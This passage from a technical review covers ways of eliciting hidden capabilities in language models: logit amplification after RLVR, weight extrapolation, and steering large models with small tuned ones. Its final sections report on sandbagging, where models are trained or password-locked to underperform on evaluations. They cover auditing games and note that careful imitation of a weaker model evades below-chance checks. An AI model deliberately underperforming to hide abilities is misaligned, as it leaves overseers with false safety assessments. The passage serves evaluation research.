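The proof of Theorem 4.1 treats each complete answer to a prompt as a single option with its own adjustable logit. At each training step, an idealised algorithm called natural policy gradient adds a fixed multiple of the answer's advantage to that logit. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the current average reward. After any number of steps, the logits of answers with higher rewards have therefore increased more.

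Let π(y) be the trained model's probability of answer y, A(y) its advantage, and d(y) the total change in its logit during training. The rate at which expected reward changes as α rises from zero is

sum over all answers y of π(y) × A(y) × d(y)

This is the covariance between reward and logit change. It is positive because training gave outputs with higher reward larger logit changes, so a small step further in the same direction must increase expected reward.

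If answers are simply right or wrong, the same assumptions lead to a much stronger result. All correct answers then receive the same total increase, and so do all wrong ones. The formula for token odds from the start of this reference then applies to success itself:

amplified success odds = trained success odds × (trained success odds / base success odds)^α

A model that RLVR had taken from 10% to 50% would reach 55% at α = 0.1 and 90% at α = 1, and a larger α would always be better. Real models do not behave like this, and the assumptions suggest several reasons:

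- In a real network all answers share the same weights, so training on one changes others, and the accumulated difference includes side effects that earned no reward.
- The idealised algorithm updates every possible answer correctly. An actual run learns from a limited number of sampled answers, and a correct solution that never comes up gets no direct push.
- The theorem concerns a prompt that was used in training, while a benchmark is supposed to consist of new ones.
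- The theorem amplifies whole answers, while the experiments amplify token by token.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real updates differ from the idealised ones, and use this to justify the gate. They argue that the few positions with large differences are where real training most resembles the steady movement that the proof assumes. This is reasonable, but it means that the theorem provides a reason to try amplification without showing how far to amplify.

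### How straight the path of training is

If training moves a model in a straight line, amplification can be interpreted as more training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Steps are Informative* in January and extended the work in a May revision titled *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. The model from before RLVR wrote 64 solutions to each AIME-24 question. The researchers recorded the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token in those solutions, then fitted a straight line to each token's log-probability against the number of training steps.

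R² measures the fit as the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Across twelve RLVR runs, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, the median R² for tokens ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. The typical token therefore had an R² above 0.7, but about a quarter to two fifths of the values in each run were below 0.7. In one run of supervised fine-tuning, the median was 0.34, though that run used a different model and a learning rate a thousand times higher than in most of the RLVR runs.

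The tokens that changed most also tended to change most linearly. Many were words that steer an argument, such as "wait", "but" and "therefore", while tokens in the middle of a calculation hardly changed. Huang and colleagues found "wait", "think", "simplify" and "combine" among the words that RLVR had promoted most. Extrapolating such a change would make the model more likely to check and restructure its work, but would have little effect on its arithmetic.

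A high R² within a training run does not guarantee a good forecast beyond it. Suppose a log-probability grows with the square root of the number of steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. A straight line fitted to the whole run still has an R² of 0.96, but a line drawn through the start and the point a quarter of the way along overestimates the total change by a factor of two. Measuring the forecast's accuracy therefore requires extrapolating from early checkpoints to later ones.

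### The gain over "standard RL"

Wang and colleagues extrapolated from two checkpoints of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The RLVR checkpoints came from DeepScaleR, an earlier open project that had trained the model on mathematics problems. Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints raised the AIME-24 score from 0.4193 to 0.4458 and the score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, from 0.1786 to 0.1976.

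The AIME-24 gain again amounts to less than one question. If Wang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per question, as in their other AIME results, the gain is 51 more correct answers out of 1,920. The LiveCodeBench result is more interesting because that benchmark tests coding, while the training data was mathematics. This fits the idea that the amplified difference consists largely of general working habits.

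The result is hard to interpret as a measure of capability because Wang and colleagues label the baseline "Standard RL" without stating which two checkpoints they extrapolated from or which α they used for these scores. For the related method of extrapolating weights, they recommend tuning the strength on validation data because the best value depends on the task. If they instead chose α by its score on AIME-24, the gain has the same upward bias as the best of ten settings in the Qwen study.

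The baseline matters because long RLVR runs can deteriorate. In entropy collapse, a model puts so much probability on one next token that its solutions lose variety, and its training can become unstable. Wang and colleagues found that the weights stop changing linearly near this point. They suggest it is plausible that extrapolation beat standard RL because it preserves the direction of improvement from the stable period and avoids the damage of the late steps.

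If that is right, part of the gain comes from comparing the amplified model with one that had trained for too long, and stopping the training earlier would capture that part without amplification. The baseline does not look badly collapsed, since its score of 0.4193 is higher than the 0.3828 that the January version gives for 1,200 steps of ordinary training. How much of the remaining 2.7 points comes from avoiding late damage is unknown, but one could find out by scoring all the real checkpoints. If the best of them also reached 0.4458, amplification would have been a substitute for early stopping. If none came close, amplification would have produced a better score than this training run reached at any point.

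Wang and colleagues report more about how far they could extrapolate with weights than with logits. They drew a line through the weights of the model before RLVR and the checkpoint at step 300, and extended it to later steps. The AIME-24 score peaked at close to 0.36 at the equivalent of step 900, then fell. The model actually trained to step 800 scored 0.349, so extrapolation roughly kept up with real training for about 600 steps past step 300. After that, real training continued to improve the model.

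Extrapolation could go further when real training corrected the direction along the way. Alternating 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps raised the score above 0.38 after 180 real steps, while standard training needed 1,100. The need for correction shows that the later steps of RLVR contain some information that the early direction lacks. The alternating method did worse than standard training on LiveCodeBench at two of the four training budgets, so improvement in mathematics did not reliably carry over to code.

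### Extrapolating weights with RELEX

Forecasts are useful mainly because long RLVR runs are expensive. According to a model card on Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues' own run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 32 H100 processors about 150 hours. In May 2026, *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues) introduced RELEX, a method that aims to avoid most of that computation.

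For each weight matrix in the network, RELEX records how far the matrix has moved from its starting values at every step of a short initial period of training, such as the first 75 steps. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the single direction that accounts for most of this movement. RELEX fits a straight line to the distance moved along that direction at each step, and extends the line to predict the distance at a later step. Adding the predicted movement to the original weights produces a new model that runs by itself.

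Wei and colleagues compared RELEX against full training and both of Wang and colleagues' methods on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The extrapolation methods used the first 15% of training for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest.

| Accuracy on MATH (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 48.2 | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
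| Weight extrapolation from two checkpoints | 70.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| RELEX | 71.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Full RLVR (500 steps) | 71.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

Logit extrapolation scores lowest of these methods every time. It may not have helped at all, because some of the increase over the first row comes from the real training that all the methods had already used. Wei and colleagues did not include the unamplified early checkpoint in this comparison. But when RELEX extrapolated only from step 75 to step 100, the models scored 67.8, 79.6 and 83.7, all higher than the scores from logit extrapolation. This suggests that the early checkpoints were already about as good as their amplified versions, or better.

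The result does not contradict Wang and colleagues' gain, because the two experiments extrapolated from different points in training. Going from step 75 to step 500 is a long extrapolation, equivalent to an α of about 5.7 if the reference is the model before RLVR, and it multiplies any noise in the early difference along with the useful part. Wang and colleagues extrapolated past the end of a mature run, where the difference may be more reliable. Wei and colleagues also had less reason to tune a competing method than their own.

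RELEX also has a selection problem. Wei and colleagues tried initial periods of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps and scored each on MATH. For the two smaller models, the results that match full training come from 75 steps, the best of the four. On Qwen3-4B, observing 125 steps instead gave a worse forecast for step 500 (83.7% against 85.6%), even though it used more real training.

Extrapolating further gave little or no improvement over full RLVR. In this comparison, which extended to step 1,000, no forecast scored more than 0.2 points higher, and some scored far lower. The Qwen3-8B predicted for step 1,000 from 50 steps of training scored 22.7%, compared with 73.9% before any RLVR. An evaluator who saw only that extrapolated model would conclude that it lacked abilities the base model had.

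The best forecasts also differ from the real finished models, despite having similar scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wei and colleagues compared the predicted change in weights at step 500 with the actual change. The predicted change was 2.7 times as large, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.95, so the forecast seems to contain roughly the right amount of movement in the true direction, along with a lot of movement in other directions. The extra movement might not affect mathematics but could affect something else, so a developer should not assume that a model built this way would refuse the same requests or make the same mistakes as the finished one.

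### Ability, reliability or forecast

A higher average can come from solving new questions or from more often solving ones the model already solves sometimes. The second is more likely in the DAPO-32B experiment. The team sampled with top-p at 0.7, which removes most unlikely tokens, and at α = 0.1, a token whose odds RLVR had raised a hundredfold gains a further factor of only 1.6. A decisive step with a probability of 1% would therefore normally still not be sampled. Amplification could mainly change the choice between options that the model was already using or close to using.

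On this reading, the amplified score shows an ability that the RL-trained model already had but used unreliably. Repeated sampling is a simpler way to find such abilities. In Huang and colleagues' results, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 14.8% of AIME-24 attempts before RLVR, but 47.5% of the questions at least once in 16 tries. RLVR with DAPO raised the first figure to 35.7% and the second only to 54.1%. Allowing more attempts thus added far more than the roughly 3 points from amplifying DAPO-32B, without a second model.

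These figures also bear on the dispute about whether RLVR teaches new reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that the linearity of training supports the view that RLVR mostly strengthens what the model could already do, because the direction is set so early. Others hold that RLVR lets models combine basic skills to solve problems they could not solve before. Linearity alone doesn't settle the dispute. If the log-probability of a solution rises linearly from −20 to −1, its probability goes from about one in 500 million to 37%. No feasible number of attempts would have found the solution at the start, so in practice the model has gained an ability.

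The same example shows why a large α is harder to interpret than a small one. Extrapolating that line from an early checkpoint could make the solution common even though the checkpoint itself almost never produced it. Neither study of logit amplification reports which questions its amplified model solved that the unamplified model never did. Without that list, a higher average score cannot show that amplification uncovered a hidden capability. Even with it, evaluators would need a separate test of whether amplification drew out an ability the model already had or added a new one.

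RELEX and the early weight extrapolations make more sense as forecasts of what a training run may soon produce, which the developer can check by continuing the run. Goodfire's amplified OLMo checkpoint gave a similar warning about behaviour. For a safety evaluation, this could be more useful than a small gain on a finished model, because a developer who extrapolates from the first 15% of training and sees a dangerous ability would have time to prepare before the real model acquires it. So far, the evidence that such forecasts work for ability comes almost entirely from mathematics, where the training rewarded the skill that the test measured.

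## Steering a large model with a small tuned one

To amplify the effect of training on a model, an evaluator needs that model both before and after the training. For a large model, the trained version may not exist because it would cost too much to make. Several research groups have instead taken the difference from a pair of much smaller models and added it to a large model that never had the training:

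combined logits = target logits + α × (guide logits − guide's base logits)

The target is the large untuned model. The guide is a small tuned model, and the guide's base is that small model before tuning. In the earlier terms, the target is the starting model and the guide's base is the reference model, but the difference no longer involves the starting model.

Here α = 0 gives the untuned target, whereas until now it has usually given the trained model. Setting α = 1 adds the effect of the guide's training once. If the target were the guide's own base model, the two base terms would cancel at α = 1, leaving exactly the guide.

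Suppose the word "wait" has a probability of 0.1% in the guide's base and 5% in the guide, so training has multiplied its odds by about 53. If the word has a probability of 0.2% in the target, and the other tokens keep their proportions, the combined probability is 9.5% at α = 1 and 1.4% at α = 0.5.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that at α = 1 the same formula can be written as guide logits + (target logits − guide's base logits). In this form, the small tuned model is the starting point, and the large model adds the benefit of its size. Both forms produce identical text, so we can't tell from the formula alone which model's ability a combined score measures.

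### From DExperts to proxy-tuning

The formula comes from DExperts, a 2021 method for controlling qualities of generated text such as toxicity. DExperts subtracts the logits of an "anti-expert" model from those of an "expert" and adds the difference to the logits of a third model. According to Liu and colleagues, DExperts showed that combining several models' logits this way was effective.

Contrastive decoding (2022) needs only two models. It subtracts a small model's logits from a large one's and excludes tokens that are implausible under the large model. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *RAST* that contrastive methods make open-ended text more factual, diverse and coherent.

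Emulated fine-tuning (2023) subtracts a small untuned model from its tuned version and adds the difference to a large untuned model. Its developers mainly wanted to separate the effects of larger-scale pretraining from those of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Liu and colleagues cite the work as evidence that instruction tuning affects style more than knowledge.

Proxy-tuning (Liu et al., 2024) uses the same subtraction. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as the guide, the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from 9.6% to 32.0% on GSM, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. The guide alone scored 23.0%, and Meta's chat version of the 70B model scored 51.8%.

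The results on code show how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. Steering the untuned 13B Llama 2 with a 7B guide specialised in Python raised its score from 33.7% to 65.7% on CodexEval, which asks for short Python functions and here counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts worked. But the guide alone scored 68.9%, so the gain doesn't show that the 13B model had a large hidden ability. Across two coding benchmarks and two target sizes, the guide did better alone than when combined with the larger model in three of four cases.

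### ThinkLogit

In July 2025, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues applied the formula to long reasoning, in which a model uses thousands of tokens to try approaches, check them and correct itself. They called the method ThinkLogit and described it in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*.

The main target was Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained in long reasoning. The guide was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model 21 times smaller. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the guide by fine-tuning a small mathematics model on 800,000 worked solutions from its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

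The July version tested four sets of mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues reported five benchmarks in October, having added GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The final version, which Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) published in Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, added programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The scores are averages over eight attempts per question at α = 1:

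| Average score (%) | Target alone | Guide alone | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 58.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| Mean | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 43.5 |

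ThinkLogit beats both of its component models on every benchmark, unlike proxy-tuning, which did not do so on code. The margin over the better component is usually 5 to 8 points. On AIME 2025 it is only 0.4 points, or one more correct answer in 240 attempts, so the combination scores about the same as the guide alone. On GPQA, by contrast, the guide alone scores 28.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, yet adding its difference improved the target by 5 points. The guide probably did not supply much of the scientific knowledge behind that gain.

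The guide may be somewhat better than the table shows, because Zhang and colleagues cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens, and a model that reasons at length is more likely to reach that limit. A higher limit might raise the guide's score and shrink the margin, though it might also help the combination.

### Training the guide on the target's mistakes

For the last column of the table, the researchers trained the guide further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They sampled five solutions from each model for each question in a set of harder MATH training problems, then paired correct solutions from one model with incorrect solutions from the other. Pairs in which the target was right teach the guide to leave the target's correct solutions unchanged, while pairs in which the guide was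 right teach it to steer more strongly where the target fails.

They trained on 10,000 of these pairs. On AMC 2023, a mixture of both kinds scored 63.7%, compared with 57.2% for pairs in which only the guide was right and 51.9% for pairs in which only the target was right. The last score is lower than the target's score on its own.

The mean score was one point higher than with plain ThinkLogit. The gain came mainly from mathematics, while the score on code fell, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the pairs being entirely mathematical. Evaluators will find the variant harder to interpret than the plain method, because the guide has also been trained on thousands of graded solutions. Some of the improvement over the target may simply come from the small model's new training in mathematics.

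### Half the strength is worse than none

The July version by Zhang and colleagues gives scores at three strengths on two of the benchmarks:

| α | AIME 2025 (%) | Mean tokens | AMC 2023 (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (target alone) | 8.3 | 1,103 | 57.2 | 835 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 4,282 | 36.6 | 2,399 |
| 1 | 19.2 | 5,977 | 62.2 | 4,343 |
| 1.5 | 13.3 | 4,875 | 41.9 | 3,381 |

Guidance at half strength (α = 0.5) lowered the target's score on AMC 2023 by 20 points, leaving it well below both component models. At this strength, the target may start to reason at length but not follow through with the checks and corrections that make long reasoning useful. Consistent with this, its answers became about three times as long without becoming more accurate. The final version of the paper also reports a sweep of five strengths on AMC 2023, in which α = 1 again performed best.

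In the 2025 versions of the method, guidance began only after the target model had written 100 tokens by itself, because guiding from the first token made the text repetitive. Without this delay, the AMC 2023 score fell to 50.9%.

The formula is not always this sensitive to the strength α. Ouyang and colleagues used it with guides trained by reinforcement learning, and accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, stayed reasonably high for strengths from 0.3 to 1.5. Their guides may have been easier to combine with a target because reinforcement learning had changed relatively few of their next-token choices, whereas ThinkLogit's main guide had learned to imitate a very different style of answer. An evaluator who tried ThinkLogit only at α = 0.5 would have concluded that the target had no hidden capability.

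### The case that the target already had the skill

The titles and abstracts in this literature use the words "eliciting" or "activating" for reasoning, which implies that the large model could already reason. Decent arguments support this view.

One argument for steering a large model with a small tuned one is theoretical. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model has a known best solution, in which the tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its base probability × exp(reward / β), where β sets the size of the penalty. It follows that the log of (guide probability / base probability) equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue that adding the difference in log probabilities between the guide and its base model to the target imitates training the target on the guide's reward. If so, the guide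 contributes only a preference among answers, and the target has to generate them.

Like the Qwen team's theorem, this derivation applies to complete answers rather than single tokens. It also leaves the content of the "reward" mostly unspecified. ThinkLogit's main guide was trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the difference between the guide and its base model favours whatever those solutions had that the base model lacked. This presumably includes habits such as double-checking, but it could equally include mathematical content.

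Ouyang and colleagues took solutions written by a 32B Qwen model after reinforcement learning, fed them to the untuned 32B model one token at a time, and checked whether its most likely next token matched the one in the solution. The tokens matched in 95.2% of cases, and many of the exceptions were words that begin a check or a new approach. They conclude that the untuned model can already produce almost all of the solution and needs steering at only a few tokens.

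This is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it sound. Most tokens in a mathematical text are easy to predict from the preceding text. In a 1,000-token solution, 4.8% means the untuned model would have written something else in 48 places, and those may be the difficult ones.

I find a small experiment with another guide more persuasive. The guide was a 1.5B model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on only two questions. It scored 13.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.1% on AIME 2025, slightly below the 32B target's 14.6% and 8.3%, but the combination scored 17.5% and 11.2%. In the July version, the target's score on 262 harder MATH problems also rose from 50.8% to 61.1%, or from 133 correct answers to 160.

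A model can't learn much mathematics from two questions, so the difference between this guide and its base must be mostly working habits or formatting. Each AIME gain is only about seven more correct answers in 240 attempts and could be chance. The MATH gain is harder to dismiss, although it was measured with only one attempt per problem, and the same guide did not change the AMC 2023 score.

### The case that the guide supplied it

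A guide can give a target knowledge the target lacks. Liu and colleagues showed this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. As the guide, they used a 7B Llama model trained on news articles retrieved for a set of multiple-choice questions about events from June 2022 onwards. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the questions rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers. The missing facts almost certainly came from the guide, since GPT-3.5 had little chance to learn them, so this gain should not be counted as a hidden capability of GPT-3.5.

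The same study fine-tuned a small guide on GSM solutions that always put the final answer after four hash signs. More than 99.7% of the combined models' answers then followed this convention, though only the guide was trained on it. The formula can therefore make an otherwise very unlikely token the most likely one, and nothing in the formula limits this to punctuation.

Ouyang and colleagues found a similar hint in their results. When an 8B Llama guide steered the 70B Llama 3.1, the larger model's score rose from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, a grade-school arithmetic benchmark, and by 6.9 points on MATH-500. Gains on the other four benchmarks were between 1 and 5 points. The researchers suggest that the two large gains might reflect the guide's training, which used problems from those two benchmarks. If steering only brought out abilities the target already had, it is not obvious why the gains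 should be largest on the benchmarks used in the guide's training.

ThinkLogit's results with a stronger guide support the same conclusion. Replacing the 1.5B guide with a 7B version raised the combined score on AIME 2024 from 22.5% to 35.8%, with the same 32B target. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the transfer of the guide's specific reasoning capabilities as well as a general reasoning style. They do not report the 7B guide's own score. If it exceeds 35.8%, the guide alone would have done better than the steered 32B model.

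### The same guide on a weaker target

Scoring the guide alone is necessary, but it isn't enough to show that the target could do the task without the guide. If the combination beats both models, each has contributed something, but the target may still have needed the guide.

A more informative comparison is to keep the guide and change the target. If the guide supplies the skill, the combined score should hardly depend on the target. If the guide only brings out what is there, a weaker target should give a correspondingly weaker result. ThinkLogit's targets all had at least 32 billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues did not run this test with a small target. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to it, by using one 7B guide on two untuned Qwen models:

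| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B untuned | 63.8 | 6.7 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 32B untuned | 68.6 | 3.3 | 52.5 | 45.3 |
| 7B guide alone | 76.3 | 15.6 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| 7B guide + 14B | 77.4 | 16.2 | 56.1 | 52.0 |
| 7B guide + 32B | 79.0 | 16.4 | 58.4 | 53.7 |
| 14B after its own reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 14.4 | 58.7 | 53.5 |
| 32B after its own reinforcement learning | 81.3 | 27.6 | 69.6 | 58.8 |

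The combined scores are very close to the guide's own. Moving from the 14B to the 32B target adds 1.7 points, while the same two models differ by 5.3 points when each is trained directly. So steering with this guide brought out only part of what the larger model could learn to do.

Ouyang and colleagues summarise such results as a recovery rate, the share of the gap between the untuned and the trained target that steering closes. Calculated from mean scores, the rate for the 14B model is 85%, but the 7B guide alone would reach 74% by the same calculation. An evaluator who saw only the recovery rate would credit the 14B model with a lot that the guide could do by itself.

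The untuned 14B and 32B models are not very different, so this is a mild test. Proxy-tuning provides a harsher one. Liu and colleagues used a 7B guide that scored 40.6% on GSM after fine-tuning on that task. With this guide, a 13B target scored 43.9% and a 70B target scored 53.9%, though both targets had scored below 10% alone. Nearly all of the 13B target's combined score could have come from the guide, but the 70B target must have added at least some of its own.

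As the target approaches the guide's base model, the combined score at α = 1 approaches the guide's score, because the formula reduces to the guide. The guide's score is therefore the baseline for every test of this kind, and the combination's gain over that baseline is the evidence about the target.

### Training the target directly, or asking it more often

If the target already has the skill, a little training should bring it out without any guide. In July, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 10,000 correct solutions written by the 1.5B guide. The fine-tuned 32B model still scored 8.3% on AIME 2025 and rose only from 57.2% to 61.6% on AMC 2023. They conclude that training the large model on the guide's solutions does not make it better at solving problems.

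I would not read much into this failure. The model's average answer on AIME 2025 grew only from 1,103 to 1,535 tokens, so the fine-tuning had apparently not even taught it to write long solutions. The fine-tuning updated only a limited set of added parameters, because full training was too expensive for the researchers.

Other models suggest that the target could do much more. Zhang and colleagues list s1.1-32B as a fully fine-tuned version of their target, trained on just 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. It averages 51.7% on the six benchmarks, against 42.5% for ThinkLogit and 35.0% for the untuned target. A thousand examples probably teach a model more about how to use its mathematics than about mathematics itself. This is better evidence of a latent skill than the combined score, and it also shows that ThinkLogit left more than half of the available improvement untouched. (The October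 version claims that the DPO variant closes 77% of the gap to s1.1-32B, but it uses a mean of 44.5% for that model, when the five scores in its own table average 50.5%. The correct figure is about 52%.)

As in the RLVR experiments, repeated sampling is a simpler check. In the July version, each model had eight attempts at each of the 100 questions in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The target alone solved 56 questions at least once, the guide 52, and ThinkLogit 64. With one attempt per question, ThinkLogit solves about 37 on average. So by the definition of capability used earlier, the target could solve more of these problems without steering than ThinkLogit solves in a single attempt.

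Steering is not obviously more efficient, either. Zhang and colleagues report that the combined model took 798 seconds per answer in their prototype, compared with 115 for the target alone, mainly because the steered answers were five times as long. An evaluator who can check answers automatically could therefore run about seven ordinary attempts in the time one steered attempt takes.

The extra eight questions that ThinkLogit solved may be new abilities of the combination, questions that the guide solves by itself, or questions that the target would solve in a few hundred attempts. A reasonable first check would be to pool the target's eight attempts with the guide's eight, since that pool must cover at least 58 questions and might well cover all 64. For any question still missing, running the target alone several hundred more times would show whether steering had drawn out an ability the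 target already had or relied on the guide for the answer.

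## Models that underperform on purpose

In the experiments so far, a model scored low because an ability was rare, half-trained or dependent on habits it had not learned. A sandbagging model has the ability intact, but its training or instructions make it fail the test.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe several ways a model could come to underperform on purpose. A developer might deliberately train a model to fail tests of dangerous capabilities. An attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might only teach the model not to use it. A capable enough model might hide an ability for strategic reasons. In each case, the developer could release the model with fewer safeguards than it needs.

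Researchers know of few natural cases of models underperforming on purpose, so they hide an ability in a model themselves and then check which methods bring it back.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The locked model therefore performs like the weak model by default. Its score with the password shows how much performance an elicitation method should recover without it.

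Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration was often enough. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Demonstration quality also mattered. After training on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model scored higher than Llama 7B but stayed below its own score with the password.

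Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade answers, but it works only if the model occasionally succeeds. It worked for code but did much worse on competition mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that could solve very few problems.

These locks may be easier to undo than natural sandbagging, because fine-tuning adds them late and they follow a simple rule. Greenblatt and colleagues locked very small models from the start of training, and these took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock.

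### The auditing games

Taylor's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could recognise sandbagging models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which of them were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models were Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, and Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises. Both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless they received a password.

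The other three were benign. Two had harmless quirks, such as switching languages, which the red team had added to attract suspicion. The third, Yew, was the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a bigger model.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, and named Cedar as the only model it would deploy. In the second phase, it could also train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct answer raised its scores above those it reached with the password, and the blue team raised its probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It still classified only two models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score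 rose by about 35 percentage points.

Fine-tuning recovered the hidden scores more reliably than any other method in the study, so it is the standard that amplification has to beat. Prompting raised some benign models' scores more than it raised Cedar's. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered none of the hidden scores.

Improvement after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that a model was sandbagging, because fine-tuning can also improve honest models. One honest model gained 10 points on GPQA, a science benchmark. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after a single demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

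Oak's result has a further complication. Its password raised its score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning recovered far more than the researchers had meant to hide. Either the demonstration taught Oak something new, or the password did not unlock everything. Results for Beren, a sandbagging model from an earlier practice game, suggest that the second can happen:

| Score (%) | Beren by default | Beren with password | Original Llama-3.3-70B |
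|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 29 | 46 | 56 |
| GPQA Diamond | 20 | 32 | 41 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 62 | 75 | 92 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58 | 62 | 82 |

On ARC Challenge, a method that restored Beren's original score of 92% would recover 30 points, more than twice as many as the password does. A score above the one reached with the password is therefore not necessarily an artifact, and whether it is depends on the model's score before it was locked.

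### Which way to amplify

A limited search found no study that applied logit amplification to a sandbagging or password-locked model. The closest work reverses a safety fine-tune to count failures. For now, one can only use the formula to predict how amplification would affect such models.

Goodfire's setup used the model after training as the starting model and the one before training as the reference, with a positive α. If the training suppressed an ability, this amplifies the suppression. Suppose a model gave the right answer to a four-option question 60% of the time before such training and 25% afterwards. Its odds fell from 1.5 to 0.33, a factor of 4.5, and each step in α changes them by that factor again:

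| α | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 0 (after suppression) | 25% |
| −1 (before suppression) | 60% |
| −2 | 87% |
| −3 | 97% |

An evaluator who tried only α = 1 would see 7% and might conclude that the model had no hidden capabilities. Reversing the suppression requires a negative α or, equivalently, a positive α with the two models' roles swapped.

At α = −2, the probability is 87%, which is higher than the model ever achieved before the suppression. This doesn't show what the suppressed model still knows, because the result would be 87% even if training had completely erased the knowledge. If each of the three wrong options had a probability of 13.3% before the suppression, and all four options have 25% after it, the suppressed model's logits for the four options are equal and don't affect the choice between them. The formula at α = −2 then doubles the earlier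 model's logits, which is the same as sampling from the earlier model at a temperature of 0.5.

Setting α = −1 gives exactly the earlier model, so an evaluator who has that checkpoint should test it directly. This takes half the computation and doesn't require choosing α. The test shows what the model could do before the suppression. To learn whether the later model still has the ability, the evaluator has to work on that model, for instance by fine-tuning it on a demonstration.

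The overshoot can be much smaller on a whole benchmark than on one question. For example, a model might score 60% because it is 95% reliable on half the questions and guesses on the rest. If suppression lowers its accuracy on the first half to 25% and doesn't affect its guesses, reversal at α = −2 raises accuracy on the first half to 99.9%. The total score is then about 62%, two points too high.

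It therefore helps to check which questions improve. If reversal produces right answers on questions where the earlier model scored at chance, those answers may have come from the answer key used in the suppression training. Suppose that training lowered the probability of the right answer to one such question from 25%, which is chance, to 5%. At α = −2, the reversed model would then give the right answer 68% of the time. Testing on questions that the suppression training did not use reduces this risk.

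### Scores below chance

Guessing on four-option questions gives an expected score of 25%. If a model scores far below that while still choosing valid options, it must be using some information about the right answers to avoid them.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt indicated an evaluation. The model scored 85% without such a cue and 4% with one. On a test of 100 questions, a guesser would score 4% or lower about once in 57 million attempts. An evaluator could notice such a low score without a second model, a password or access to the weights.

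The same study included eleven password-locked models. The paper describes the locked scores as near chance, but the gaps it reports imply that some were far lower, which makes the underperformance easier to detect. For the largest model, the scores with and without the password differed by 98 points, so the locked score was at most 2%.

Formatting problems can also push a score below chance, so evaluators should first check that the model's answers are valid options. The warning applies only to ordinary scores. The 7% at α = 1 in the earlier table is also below chance, but a model that had forgotten the answer would get the same score, because the formula uses the earlier model's logits to determine which option to avoid.

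A model that sandbags more carefully would not be detectable this way. Cedar, for example, imitated a real weaker model, including its plausible mistakes, so it scored about as well as that model.

### Reference-grafting

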